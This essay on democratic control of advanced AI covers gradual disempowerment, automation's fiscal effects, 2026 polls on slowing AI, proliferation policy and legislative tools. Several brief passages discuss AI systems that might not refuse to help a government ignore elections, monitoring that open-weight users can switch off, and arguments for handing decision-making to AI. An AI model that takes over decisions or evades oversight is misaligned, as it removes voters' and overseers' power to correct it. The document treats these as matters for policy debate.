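A rival won't accept treaty limits that the next election could cancel, so voters have to give up some power to reverse an agreement if they want one at all. That exchange is fair if their representatives approved it, but much less fair if a president made the promise alone. In trade policy, Congress has set negotiating aims in advance and then voted on the finished text without amendments. It could do the same for AI and still let negotiators move quickly.

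In a competitive market, customers can refuse a product or switch to another, but nobody chooses the overall pace. An employer who thinks automation is going too fast may still automate, because a cheaper rival would otherwise take its customers. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes how competitors can become trapped in a system that none of them wanted, and argues that escaping it requires better coordination rather than better morals. Voters who dislike the result have no chief executive or minister to blame. They can still elect a government that regulates the market, as long as governments continue to care what voters think.

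### Losing leverage without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains why governments might stop caring about their citizens. Companies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well, it argues, because they needed people to function. A company needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Once AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, organisations that keep using people fall behind those that replace them.

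Losses of income and political influence reinforce each other. People with lower incomes have less political influence, so they are less able to win laws that protect their incomes. This can happen without a coup or an AI that seeks power, and people may not notice until they have too little influence left to reverse it.

Being needed as workers and soldiers probably makes it easier for people to win and keep political power, but it isn't the only source of that power. David Duvenaud, one of the six co-authors, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that democracy came from competitive pressure. He argues that countries that schooled their people and gave them a say in politics ended up with stronger armies and richer economies. But the Soviet Union needed millions of educated workers and soldiers and gave them no real vote, and India became a democracy when most of its people couldn't read.

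Some oil-rich states suggest that governments can be less accountable when their money doesn't come from their people's work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, points to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It exaggerates when it says most of their citizens live in abject poverty, but none of the three is a model of accountable government. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a national fund, as a counterexample. But Norway had democratic institutions long before it found oil. The lesson for AI is that the public should settle how to share the money it generates while governments still depend on workers.

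In the short run, automation may leave governments poorer. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the EU, where most countries tax wages more heavily than capital. In its main case, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards capital. If public services grow with demand, automating more of them puts extra pressure on the budget in all but two member states. The model assumes full employment, so job losses could strain budgets further.

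Automation can create a political problem as well as a financial one, because it can leave a government dependent on the owners of capital, rather than workers, for most of its revenue. Suppose a government taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%. If workers receive €60 of every €100 the economy produces, the government collects €32, three quarters of it from workers. Now suppose automation raises output to €112 but leaves workers only a tenth of it. Revenue falls to under €25. Raising the tax on capital to about 27% would bring revenue back to €32, but the government would then depend even more on the owners of capital, who would provide 86% of its revenue.

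*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would still have the vote and could use it to regulate AI and redistribute the gains. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks a permanent underclass is untenable in a democracy, because voters in widespread economic pain would force the government to act. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he concedes that this assumes democracy survives, and that AI could weaken the checks that protect it. Elections bind a government partly because officials and soldiers would refuse to help it ignore the result, but AI systems might not refuse.

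*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection. It argues that even if wages vanish, people will still own the capital, so AI's income will go to them. If developers can make AI reliably do what people intend, presidents and executives will have truthful AI advisers and are unlikely to let themselves become powerless. The essay estimates that everyone losing control despite such AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by AI with the wrong aims. This is a good answer to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no shares and run no company.

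Resistance could also interrupt the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. American voters' rejection of data centres in 2026 supports that criticism. But local governments still needed those voters' approval, and companies still needed their land. Resistance works best while people have such leverage, so the theory of Kulveit and colleagues is more convincing as a reason to act early than as a forecast of decline.

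### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Large majorities of Americans already say they want AI to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report surveys of adults nationwide. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers likely voters, as does a Data for Progress survey reported by Common Dreams.

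| Poll | Sample and date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, published 30 September | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | Four options on pace | Slow down 47%, stop until safety can be evaluated 30% |
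| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | The same kind of ban, or mandatory safety standards? | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September | Pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |

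Support for stopping ranges from 21% to 68%, depending largely on what else people could choose. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support fell by 42 points when mandatory standards were offered as the alternative. Data for Progress asked about two measures together, so someone who wanted a pause but not a permanent ban had to accept or reject both. Respondents may also have understood "superintelligence" differently from Sanders and Casar, whose bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word even to AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks.

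Americans probably want AI development to be slower and regulated, and many would probably accept a ban if the alternative were no rules at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute polled people who had volunteered for online surveys, so its stated margin of error of 4.2 points may understate the uncertainty.

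*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider human control of AI highly important, and about as many say the same of protecting workers. About half say it of innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These ratings don't show which goals people would give up if they had to choose, or how much they care about any of them compared with other concerns, such as rent.

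Votes are even harder to predict. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. People who trust neither party have no obvious way to vote for slower AI. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Democratic presidential hopefuls avoided taking a position on a pause, while midterm candidates in both parties were quicker to support limits on data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. It is easier for politicians to promise to stop a building than to promise to stop a training run that nobody outside the company can see.

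### Whether safety needs fewer hands

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. People who share the first fear can support opposite policies. Someone who worries about terrorists will want fewer people to have powerful AI, while someone who worries about presidents and billionaires will want more people to have it.

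Barak leans towards wider access. The essay opposes measures that reduce competition between AI providers, restrict advanced AI to a chosen few or hand more control to a supposedly good AI. It accepts narrow restrictions on specific, measurable dangers. Barak thinks a pause might entrench the leading developers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that already had nuclear weapons. He still thinks a verified pause should remain an option.

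The case for access is strongest in computer security. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers over time, because even a small hospital could have agents that install updates and watch its network all night. The case is less clear for biological weapons. Barak would restrict what models say about them to gain time to build better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines faster.

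Others give more weight to how easily wide access could go wrong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pair their plan for deterrence with one for nonproliferation, which would keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists. If ten organisations hold a model that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance a year of misusing it, the yearly risk is about 10%. If ten million people have the model, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 63%. This calculation leaves out what defenders could do with the model, so it is a poor guide to the risk from hacking and a better one to the risk from a pathogen that nobody knows how to stop.

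Barak answers that developers can monitor users as well as refuse their requests, since a spy who expects to be caught may never try. This works for a model on the developer's servers, but someone who downloads open weights can switch the monitoring off.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting resilience before nonproliferation. Resilience means being able to limit damage and recover from it, whoever has the technology. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge and money needed to build models are becoming more widely available, and that it leaves society relying on a few companies, any of which could fail. Their preferred measures include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences in fields such as computer security.

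Many of these measures are easier to agree on because they are useful whether or not AI spreads. They are less reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic, because society might be too damaged to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society over decades, but governments would have much less time to prepare if automated research made models improve very quickly. A sensible compromise would keep ordinary models widely available and restrict particular capabilities for as long as defenders need to prepare. A public body would decide when to lift each restriction.

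The Foresight Institute has set out two futures that avoid both a closed elite and an uncontrolled market. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts. In the tool-AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act alone. In the d/acc pathway, many separate groups develop technology and put defensive uses first. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration.

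Tool AI would protect the public's leverage most directly, because institutions would still need people to make decisions. But companies already sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and a firm that gave them up alone would lose business. This pathway needs a law or an agreement that binds rivals to the same rule. The d/acc pathway would leave fewer decisions with any one company or state, but somebody has to pay for the chips, and five American companies own most of them. Both pathways would need substantial government action to begin.

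### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should keep making the decisions at all. Axios reported on the 25th, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The companies took these positions:

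- Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.
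- Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, did the same.

Axios stood by its report, which also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a serious case that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to AI that truly served human interests could be a grave mistake. Barak thinks that AI "should serve humanity, not lead it" and that elected institutions should decide how governments use it. An AI might make better decisions than a minister, but voters could not remove it if they disagreed about what "better" meant.

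Amodei's distinction is useful but blurs when an AI does enough tasks. Deciding one disability benefit claim is a task, but an AI that decides every claim in a country, and whose decisions officials almost never overturn, is making policy. A legislature could require a named official to answer for such a system, with enough staff and time to check its decisions and the power to reverse them.

### Tools for democratic control

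Legislatures have several other ways to keep or regain influence over AI, but few of them suit every trajectory.

| Instrument | Where it could help most | Where it would struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Concentration and slowdown, where laws can reach the companies | Arms race, where officials classify the most useful facts |
| Whistleblower protection | Arms race and diplomacy, where hidden projects matter most | Any trajectory in which AI replaces the staff who might speak up |
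| Public compute | Concentration, where public bodies need an independent supplier | Arms race, where the military may take it over |
| Antitrust | Concentration | Slowdown and diplomacy, if companies have to coordinate |
| Citizens' assemblies | Slowdown and diplomacy, which leave time to deliberate | Arms race, with its secrecy and haste |
| Shared dividends | Concentration, or a treaty with a few licensed firms | Strong competition, which leaves little profit to share |

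Congress already has bills for the first two. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers publish how they weigh risks before using a new model internally. They would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential risk reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security flaws, violations of the law or dangers to the public. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 70% of Republicans supported such protection.

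Fist and colleagues support these requirements, but want companies to decide whether to publish how far they have automated their research. The requirements would then omit the facts voters most need to judge the pace of AI. But publishing more won't help if nobody can use the information. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) warns of "meaningless transparency", like the privacy notices that people accept without reading. Barak suggests giving legislators, courts and journalists strong AI, which could read the huge number of documents in which an agency might hide its mistakes.

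Public compute could supply AI for oversight without relying on the companies under scrutiny. A government could buy the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips for roughly $100 million, plus the cost of buildings and electricity. That would be enough to run and test good open-weight models, but it is less than 1% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Public compute is therefore more realistic as a tool for oversight than as a way to compete with the leading developers.

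Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen residents, who hear evidence and recommend a policy. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly could help decide what would count as "strong public buy-in" for ending a ban on superintelligence, and its members would have to weigh trade-offs that people can ignore when they answer a poll. Its advice would have little influence unless the legislature had to debate it and respond.

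Antitrust can reduce the money available for dividends. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain and finds that most of the lasting profit goes to the owners of AI technology, through licence fees. A tax on robots doesn't cover those fees, and ordinary corporation tax collects little from them because the British firms that pay them can deduct them. A levy on AI revenue would work better. If competition lowers the fees, customers pay less, but the levy also raises less.

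A government has to choose how much of the benefit people receive as low prices and how much as income, and what form the income takes. A future government could cut a yearly payment just when people had lost the jobs that gave them leverage. Voting shares that citizens owned outright would be harder to take away and would give them some say in how the companies used AI.
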